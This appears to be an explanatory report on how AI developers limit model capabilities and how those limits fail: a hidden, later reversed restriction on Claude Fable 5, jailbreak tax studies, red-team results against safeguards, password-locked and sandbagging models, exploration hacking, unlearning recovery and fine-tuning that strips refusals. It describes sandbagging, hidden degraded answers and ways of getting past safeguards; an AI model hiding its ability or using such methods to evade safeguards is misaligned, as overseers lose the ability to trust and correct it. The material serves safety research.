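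The system card named three ways to hold back the model. The first was prompt modification, in which the service changes the text that reaches the model, perhaps by adding an instruction the user never sees. The second was a steering vector, a list of numbers that the service adds to the model's activations as it works. Engineers can make one by recording the activations behind, for example, careless answers and thorough answers, then subtracting the thorough set from the careless set. Adding the result pushes new answers towards carelessness. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The service can apply the extra weights to some requests only.

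It is hard to weaken a model in this way without breaking it. Early prototypes repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail, and Anthropic also investigated these failures as possible signs of distress. It reported that the version it launched didn't increase those signs.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company imposed the limit to avoid speeding up competitors who might be less careful. It hid the limit because, according to a later company statement quoted by Willison (2026), users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. Users can reword a request until a visible notice disappears, but they can't tell whether a hidden safeguard caused a mediocre answer. Anthropic therefore thought it could aim a hidden limit more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few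 false positives.

Secrecy also made that last claim hard to check. A customer whose harmless request set off a visible safeguard could complain, but one who received a secretly weakened answer would probably blame the model or herself. A researcher might abandon a good idea because Fable's deliberately poor code made it look bad. The low rate was little comfort to people in the field, because they could not tell which answers had been weakened.

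Both critics and usual allies of Anthropic reacted angrily, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. In another post, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, Ball called weakening answers without telling the user "shockingly hostile".

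Other critics objected to the limit even if Anthropic disclosed it. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research, so the leading company would pull further ahead. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers who need to build AI tools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using Fable to develop leading models, but that hiding the limit was a serious mistake.

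Anthropic announced the reversal on 10 June and had revised the system card by the next day. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This follows from its original reasoning, since a safeguard that people can probe needs a wider safety margin.

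The change addressed Ball's complaint but not Howard's, because the limit on AI research remained. Willison welcomed the notices but wrote that it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals.

### Should customers know what is answering them?

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the episode exposed a more general problem, which is that a developer can train a model to be honest and still deliver dishonest answers to selected customers. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to help as well as it can or to be open about where it is falling short. The hidden limit made the service help less than it could and conceal this, and Anthropic didn't have to change the model's training to impose it.

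Forethought, a research organisation, worries about uses much worse than protecting a lead in AI. A company could make its model favour a particular government, or change its answers to members of one political party. It could apply such a change to a single person and withdraw it quickly. Governments might also press companies to do this once the companies had the tools, as some have pressed social media companies to hide or promote some kinds of speech.

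The Fable episode is good evidence that such changes are technically possible, but it doesn't show that companies are making them secretly. Anthropic disclosed its limit, although in a place where few customers would look. Still, a customer who relies on a model for medical or legal questions has good reason to want evidence that nobody has interfered with it.

Telling customers which model is answering would solve only part of the problem. It would have helped the subscriber who thought GPT-5.3-Codex was answering when it was GPT-5.2, but not an AI researcher under Anthropic's original limit, because the model answering her really was Fable 5, with altered instructions or activations. The guarantee has to cover the whole service, including anything that changes the model's behaviour for only some requests.

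Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to make undisclosed changes of this sort, prominently disclose any they do make, and publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service should behave. Prominence matters because Anthropic had already disclosed the hidden limit in its system card, so a pledge that required disclosure without saying where would have allowed it. A notice on each affected answer is better still, because a researcher can't tell from a general warning whether to trust a particular piece of code.

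Anthropic already told users when it limited answers on cybersecurity and biology, where a successful jailbreak could do the most direct harm. The best argument against such notices is the company's original one, that they help people find ways round a safeguard, but it would be odd to accept that risk with cyberattacks and refuse it with chip design. A notice only has to tell the user that the service has limited the answer. The company can keep the classifier's workings, its rules and the details of its monitoring private.

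A pledge would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can send the same questions from many accounts and compare the answers. This might reveal a change that affects everybody, but it would probably miss one aimed at 0.03% of traffic. Forethought accepts that pledges offer rather weak protection and wants independent verification to follow. Until then, it hopes a clear public promise would give employees good grounds to speak out if their company broke it.

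## How much ability does a jailbreak recover?

A good jailbreak of a strong model recovers almost all the ability that the safeguards were blocking. Jailbreaking weaker models often made their answers noticeably worse, which defenders could hope would limit the damage, but this loss shrinks as models improve. Protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find a jailbreak that works on more than one task. Testers spent about a thousand hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked on every task, though British government testers made some progress in a few days.

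### Why wording can defeat a safeguard

A jailbreak only unlocks ability the model already has. An attacker needs just one prompt that works, so the company has to block all of them. This is hard because developers train refusals and classifiers on a finite set of examples, while users can word a request in unlimited ways.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Second, a model learns to understand language from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower range, so it may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered.

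Classifiers have a similar problem. They are usually smaller than the models they protect, so they will miss some disguised requests that the model can understand. A stronger model can understand more of these requests, so the classifier has to improve as well. Fable 5's probe should help because it works on the model's own activations.

Even a classifier that interpreted every request correctly would get some users' intent wrong, because anyone can claim to be an authorised tester.

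### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the company blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

Minor jailbreaks of a limited product can be acceptable because the answers they release are probably harmless. The safety margin also protects against these jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

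A company can usually survive narrow jailbreaks too, because a large attack requires many of them, and finding them takes time. Suppose the safeguards block eight steps of an attack, and each step needs its own jailbreak that takes two days to find. Finding all eight takes 16 days, and the company may block the first before the attacker finds the last. A universal jailbreak might take ten days to find, but it would cover all eight steps, and the next attack would need no new jailbreak. The exception is a narrow jailbreak that unblocks something disastrous by itself, such as the hardest step in making a weapon.

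Narrow jailbreaks don't do much to weaken a limit imposed for profit, either. A customer who has to find a new trick for every task will often find it easier to buy the full version.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer a question and get it wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of performance its name and defined it as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

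jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model answers, so refusals don't affect it.

Only an expert can judge whether a model's bomb instructions would work, so the researchers used harmless questions with known answers. They made versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse maths or biology questions, attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak, and compared the answers with those of the original model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about crime, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse. In one such problem, about drug shipments, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but gave the answer as 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

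The jailbreak tax, the share of a model's accuracy lost under a jailbreak, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally got 94% of the school maths problems right, but the worst jailbreak reduced that to about 8%, a 91% loss. Other jailbreaks barely reduced the same model's accuracy. How often a jailbreak got an answer was a poor guide to the answer's quality. Some jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

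These results suggested that safeguards might limit a model even when a jailbreak got past them. Better safeguards would force attackers to use more elaborate jailbreaks, which would make the answers worse. For a product like Fable 5, the jailbreak tax would only have to reduce the jailbroken model's ability to that of the fallback, because an attacker could have used that weaker model with less trouble. Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about as large for the larger Llama models as for the smaller ones, so it seemed that the protection might last.

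### Stronger models lose less

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax falls steeply in more capable models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from people who had attacked real safeguards. These people included testers at the British and American government institutes and entrants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded text in some way.

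The researchers tested the jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, as harmless substitutes for questions about weapons. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 jailbreaks.

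| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| **WMDP Bio** (biology close to weapons work) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| **VCT** (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| **ProtocolQA** (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| **CloningScenarios** (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

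When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, and without that test its average loss would be about 3.5%. Opus 4.6 lost about 11% with its ordinary settings, so an attacker can apparently reduce the loss by paying for more thinking.

A jailbreak typically reduced a model to about the level of one a step or two weaker, which is roughly the ability a fallback would have given the attacker. But Opus 4.6 at maximum effort kept most of its lead. Jailbroken, it beat the normal Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests and came within a few points of the normal Opus 4.5 on four of them.

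Much of the difference between models comes from how well they decode the questions. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded a question correctly were much more likely to answer it correctly. The Llama results may have looked different because the earlier experiment relied less on codes and used weaker models.

### Reasoning suffers more than recall

To estimate how much reasoning each test requires, Zhu and colleagues measured how much normal scores rose when the models could reason before answering. Scores rose by 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, and by 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Jailbroken models lost an average of 12.0% of their normal accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

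One possible explanation, which the researchers didn't test, is that a complicated jailbreak takes up capacity the model needs for reasoning, so small errors build up from step to step. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five tests, which also differed in subject and length. If the pattern holds, a jailbreak preserves more of the model's ability for someone looking for a dangerous fact than for someone who needs a long plan worked out. The loss of ability would then be a weaker protection in biology, where more of the danger lies in specific facts, than in cybersecurity.

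A preliminary experiment with longer tasks supports the same conclusion. The researchers had a version of Opus 4.6 without safeguards carry out open-ended biology research as an agent. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to this kind of work, so a skilled attacker might lose less than 40%. But the agent often slipped back into plain text, which a real monitor would have flagged, so the attacker might also not get through at all.

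### The strongest jailbreak costs almost nothing

The loss of ability also depends on the jailbreak. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's classifier. Some elaborate codes got 52–92% of the requests through, but the model lost about a third of its ability. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, 92–100% got through and the model lost less than 5% of its ability. Zhu and colleagues think the loss is so small because the method leaves the question unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did not make the answers any worse.

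They conclude that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on the jailbreak tax. Risk assessors should lower their estimate of how much a jailbroken model helps its user only if someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

The experiment covered only one company's models, and harmless questions may not be a perfect substitute for dangerous ones. But Anthropic would have benefited from finding that jailbreaks greatly reduce a model's ability, so its researchers' finding of a small loss is more believable. Anthropic's newer models are stronger than Opus 4.6, so jailbreaks probably reduce their ability even less.

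### Attacking Fable 5 before launch

If a successful jailbreak restores nearly all of a model's ability, it matters a lot how hard one is to find. Anthropic tested this difficulty with a series of hacking tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Many testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

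| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public bug bounty** | Opus 4.8 version | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, on simpler tasks |
| **Private bug bounty** | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
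| **Trajectory Labs** | Opus 4.8 version | Five days adapting an earlier method | A working attack on a Firefox flaw |
| **10a Labs** | Mostly Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours | No success in creating ransomware |

At launch, Anthropic reported that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. This is good evidence, but nearly all those hours went into attacking the Opus 4.8 version. The entrants also couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

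The UK institute got further in less time. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to take several steps of an attack, though not to complete long tasks reliably. The institute was still working on the method when Fable 5 launched. It warned that these were interim results and that the time they took doesn't show how Fable 5 compares with other models. At the end of June, Anthropic described the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far, including one from Amazon researchers, as minor. If Anthropic was including the institute's jailbreak, that description seems to understate it.

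Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. The method's near-perfect record against the biology classifier therefore didn't carry over easily to the new cybersecurity safeguards.

The clearest comparison between models comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, which could send up to 400 messages per task and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Most of the tasks were simple, so these figures measure how often the safeguards failed, not how much damage an attacker could do.

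Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. The UK institute's quick success with a new jailbreak suggests that known jailbreaks are much easier to resist than new ones.

### Later models

Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to an updated version of the automated attacker. It had found no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1 in its most serious category. That category includes only jailbreaks that are universal and easy to find and use, so this is a weaker claim than having found no universal jailbreak.

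Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it produced one with help from a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

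The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker trained on many kinds of jailbreak. The attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information for only two, both dual-use.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. It retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks. Its safety overview gives no success rates or testing hours, so readers can't compare the result with Anthropic's.

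### Slow enough to catch

In its launch announcement, Anthropic called it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. It expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

A government or a successful criminal group can spare several days of expert work, so the protection depends largely on how quickly the company detects and blocks a jailbreak. Suppose a group spends five days finding a universal jailbreak, and the company blocks it after two days of use. The group has worked five days for two days of access and has to start again. If detection takes two months, the same work gives the group 60 days of access. Stored traffic and reports from outside researchers can help the company detect a jailbreak sooner, but a group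 that uses its jailbreak sparingly will be harder to notice.

Tests of limited length give some evidence of how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but less than one might expect from the number of hours. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000*r*), which is about 5% when *r* is 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. So 1,000 hours without a jailbreak can't rule out a rate slightly below that with 95% confidence. At such a rate, a thousand people each trying for an hour a day could find almost three jailbreaks a day.

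The true rate may be far lower, but the UK institute's results show that one person's hour of work isn't equal to another's. Attackers also build on earlier work, so a short test that starts from nothing can make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Trajectory Labs, for example, developed its Firefox method against an older version of the safeguards and then needed five days to adapt it.

Tests can also make the classifiers look weaker than they are. Bug bounty entrants are supposed to keep trying after a block, but a customer who triggered the classifiers thousands of times would probably lose their account. Anthropic's aim depends just as much on how quickly it would notice a working jailbreak in customers' ordinary traffic, which none of these tests measured.

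## What can fine-tuning undo?

Fine-tuning can undo most limits that only hide an ability, sometimes with a single example. It changes the model's weights, so the limit stays off, whereas a jailbreak has to work again on each new request. Fine-tuning also brings back most of the knowledge that developers try to make models forget with the usual methods. It is much less effective at adding an ability the model never had.

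Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune.

### A thin layer over the old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a small adjustment, which they call a wrapper, on top of those abilities.

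The researchers worked mostly with very small models whose abilities they could define exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. Suppose the model could count As and is trained to count Bs, but every training string has exactly three more Bs than As. The model can get every training answer right by counting the As and adding three. It seems to have learned to count Bs, but it gives wrong answers on strings where the difference isn't three.

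Removing a few weights or neurons often disabled a wrapper, and the model then used its original ability again. Further training on a related task also brought hidden abilities back within a few steps. Small language models trained on children's stories behaved similarly.

Jain and colleagues warn that if refusal training is also a wrapper, a customer could remove it by accident while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose. But their models were far simpler than commercial ones, so the finding needed testing on larger models.

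### Models that need a password

A company could sell everyone the same model but give only its best customers a password that makes the model write good code. Other customers would get code like a much weaker model's, and they couldn't tell from the answer that a better one was available.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied whether safety testers could find abilities that a model was hiding. Their experiment is also the closest one to a deliberately limited product. They trained each model on good answers to prompts that included a password, and on a weak model's answers to prompts that didn't. The locked models had about seven billion weights, while the weak model they imitated on most tasks had one billion. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden ability without using the password.

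| Task | Good examples needed | Ability restored |
|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | Often one | Nearly all |
| **Competition maths** | Often one | Nearly all |
| **Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects** | A few hundred | Nearly all |
| **Explaining the mistake in a piece of code** | A few, with little gain from more | Well short of all |

The ability to program must already have been in the model's weights, because one worked solution can't teach it. The example only showed the model which of its two ways of answering to use. The multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less to learn from than a page of code.

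Unlocking also spread between subjects. Examples from one branch of maths unlocked the others, and for a model locked on both maths and programming, examples from one helped unlock the other. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password. If a company sold separate passwords for separate features, a customer who unlocked one by fine-tuning might therefore unlock several. Examples from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked were much less useful.

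Recovery fell short on the code explanations because the training examples were worse than the answers the model could give with the password. When the researchers trained it on answers like those instead, it recovered almost completely. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own best, however many examples they saw. An attacker who wants expert help may therefore need expert examples, which are scarcest for the most advanced abilities.

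The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. This requires a way to mark answers but doesn't require examples. It restored most of the ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating such a weak model that its attempts were rarely correct, which left little for training to strengthen. For instance, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has about a 53% chance of containing no correct answer.

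In a fifth task, which used tiny models and simple made-up functions, Greenblatt and colleagues compared locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training. The locks present from the start took two to four times as many examples to undo, but still not many. They made no special effort to build locks that resist fine-tuning, though a company worried about misuse might.

### Stronger locks

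Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere made the locks harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability. One model, Cedar, was a 70-billion-weight Llama model that imitated an eight-billion-weight Llama unless it received a password. Asked how many musical instruments were in a list, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it.

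The second team studied the models' answers and tried different prompts, then said it was confident that only Cedar, of the five models, was fit to deploy. But training on a single correct example of a task fully restored the hidden performance of both locked models. Training them to stop refusing didn't work, because they weren't refusing. Training them on examples from tasks where they weren't underperforming didn't work either.

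This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model already had the ability. The model may have learned it during fine-tuning.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built locks specifically to defeat reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning method they used compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another, so if every attempt is equally bad, there is nothing to strengthen. Their models avoided good attempts on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related tasks, and reinforcement learning failed to restore the locked abilities. But training on harmless worked examples quickly undid the locks, because the examples supplied the good attempts the models had been avoiding.

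An attacker may be able to unlock a model without training it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed the activations of eleven password-locked models as they ran, without changing their weights. This recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It failed against locks reinforced with circuit breaking, but O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can quickly undo circuit breaking.

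### Making a model forget

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a lock can try unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026) divides the methods into two families. The first changes the weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the unwanted subject while keeping its performance on others. This risks badly damaging the model's general ability. The second leaves the weights alone and interferes with the model's inputs, processing or answers as it runs. This protects general ability but may leave the knowledge in place, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the interference.

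*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) sets a strict standard for removal. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the unlearning worked, nobody should be able to tell from the model's weights whether the true answer was 1948 or 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

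They couldn't measure this directly, so they used retraining as a test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and then retrained the model on four-fifths of the same facts. Finally, they asked it about the remaining fifth. The date of one event rarely reveals the date of another, so a model that did well on the remaining questions must still have had the answers. They scored the result as a recovery rate:

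recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts that Llama 3 learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with each of the three unlearning methods tried. The attacker used only 628 questions, none of which contained the answers being tested.

The 88% recovery rate slightly exaggerates how much knowledge came back, because the questions were multiple choice. Suppose the original model gets 80% right and guessing among four answers gets 25%. Recovering 88% of the original score then means scoring about 70%, which still restores about 83% of the model's advantage over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery either. In one test, the researchers pushed unlearning so far that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back much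 of what it was supposed to forget.

The results were different for invented birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so these two methods had probably left very little to recover. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does. A company that tests unlearning on newly taught facts could therefore greatly overestimate how well its method removes the knowledge it is worried about.

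Deeb and Roger's test works only when learning some facts doesn't help a model predict the others, so it can't show whether a company has removed a skill like programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

### Copying the model without the ability

Training a model to stop showing knowledge can leave that knowledge in its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this with two small models, one that had learned English and Korean and one that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to give almost exactly the same outputs as the English-only model, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because it still had much of its Korean.

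The researchers also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to give the same outputs as the English-only model. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Its weights had never contained any Korean, and the outputs it copied could not have taught it any.

Their remedy is to apply ordinary unlearning to a model and then distil it into a fresh one, leaving the unwanted ability behind. In tests that removed Korean or multiplication and division, the distilled models were much harder to retrain than models that had only been through unlearning. Some resisted almost as well as models trained on filtered data. As with the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, someone with enough data and time could still teach them the missing ability.

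The drawback is that the developer has to train much of the model again. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

starting weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

When *α* is 0, the developer keeps the old model, including its hidden knowledge. As *α* rises, the developer keeps less of it, so the new model is harder to retrain but takes more computing to repair. *β*, which sets the strength of the noise, mattered less.

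At its strongest, the method made a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing that retraining would take. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data. If retraining cost $100 million, the method would cost $60–80 million, a lot to pay to remove one ability. It is much more attractive to a company that already planned to distil the model into a smaller, cheaper version.

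The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method to Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, to remove knowledge related to weapons. The model became harder to retrain, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and some other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers suspect they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

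### Training a model to resist retraining

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model's safeguards against later fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen such defences by how they hinder the attacker. Some make it hard for the model to learn harmful behaviour. Others let it learn that behaviour but try to make its general ability collapse in the process, so that it complies with harmful requests but is too incapable to be useful.

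All of these defences assume a limited attacker. For example, a developer may simulate a short attack during training and adjust the model until that attack fails. But the developer must finish the defence before releasing the weights, after which the attacker can choose how long to train. One possible result is that the first steps of the attacker's training achieve little, but an attacker who keeps going makes quick progress. The paper compares this to nearly flat ground that leads to a slope.

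To test this, the researchers applied six defences to four open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three training strengths, for a total of 72 runs. They scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how useful its answers to harmful requests were.

In all 72 runs, the models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. With Llama 3.1 at the strongest setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the same model without a defence finished at 0.528.

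Other results at that setting were more varied. General ability here is the share of ordinary test questions that the model answered correctly.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Vaccine on Llama 2** | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| **CTRAP on Zephyr** | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| **VAA on Qwen3** | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
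| **VAA on Zephyr** | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA did best, but the models lost much of their ability. After the attack, the Qwen3 model did about as well on questions as someone guessing, so it would have been of little use to an attacker. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but the defended model was already much weaker than the ordinary Zephyr, which scored 0.664, so few customers would choose it.

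Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and used a single set of harmful examples, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance. They also can't say whether VAA would protect Zephyr against a longer attack. But their attack was no more sophisticated than the ones these defences were built to resist, and a real attacker could also change the data or the training method. Earlier researchers found that changes as small as a different random seed could overturn favourable results for two other defences.

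These defences mainly protect a model's refusal to help. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning through 10,000 steps, compared with 3,375 here, because they lacked the underlying knowledge.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer that can't stop people from retraining an open-weight model can at least test what they would get. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how its researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as useful as possible for misuse. They assumed an attacker with real expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

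Fine-tuning easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and the model kept its general ability. On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline score.

Adding new ability was harder. The researchers trained gpt-oss to research biology questions with a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find. It still fell short of human experts at correcting such procedures. Compared with a version of OpenAI's o3 that didn't refuse, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. On a separate set of tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models did about equally well.

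Cybersecurity training barely helped. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its score on the hardest puzzles rose only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. On simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed anything without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there was no hidden ability to unlock. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and the training didn't correct those general faults.

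OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI released the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in either area. For biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI had a stake in this result, but it used its own best training methods and stated the test's weaknesses. For instance, the training sets used in the test were fairly small, and an attacker might gain more by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but this had no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

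The conclusion applies only to a model of that strength. Six months later, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and removing the refusals from a model like that would make much more harmful capability available. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open-weight models might reach the High level if AI kept improving at a similar pace.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" points out a problem with judging each release by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of releases could each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. The paper's own comparison probably underestimated what rival open-weight models could already do, because only gpt-oss was fine-tuned for misuse.

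### Downloaded weights and hosted fine-tuning

Removing refusals from an open-weight model no longer takes expertise. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes a Financial Times investigation in which reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware. The maker of the software they used said that people had created more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. These figures are his own, and one person may download many models. Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own before release.

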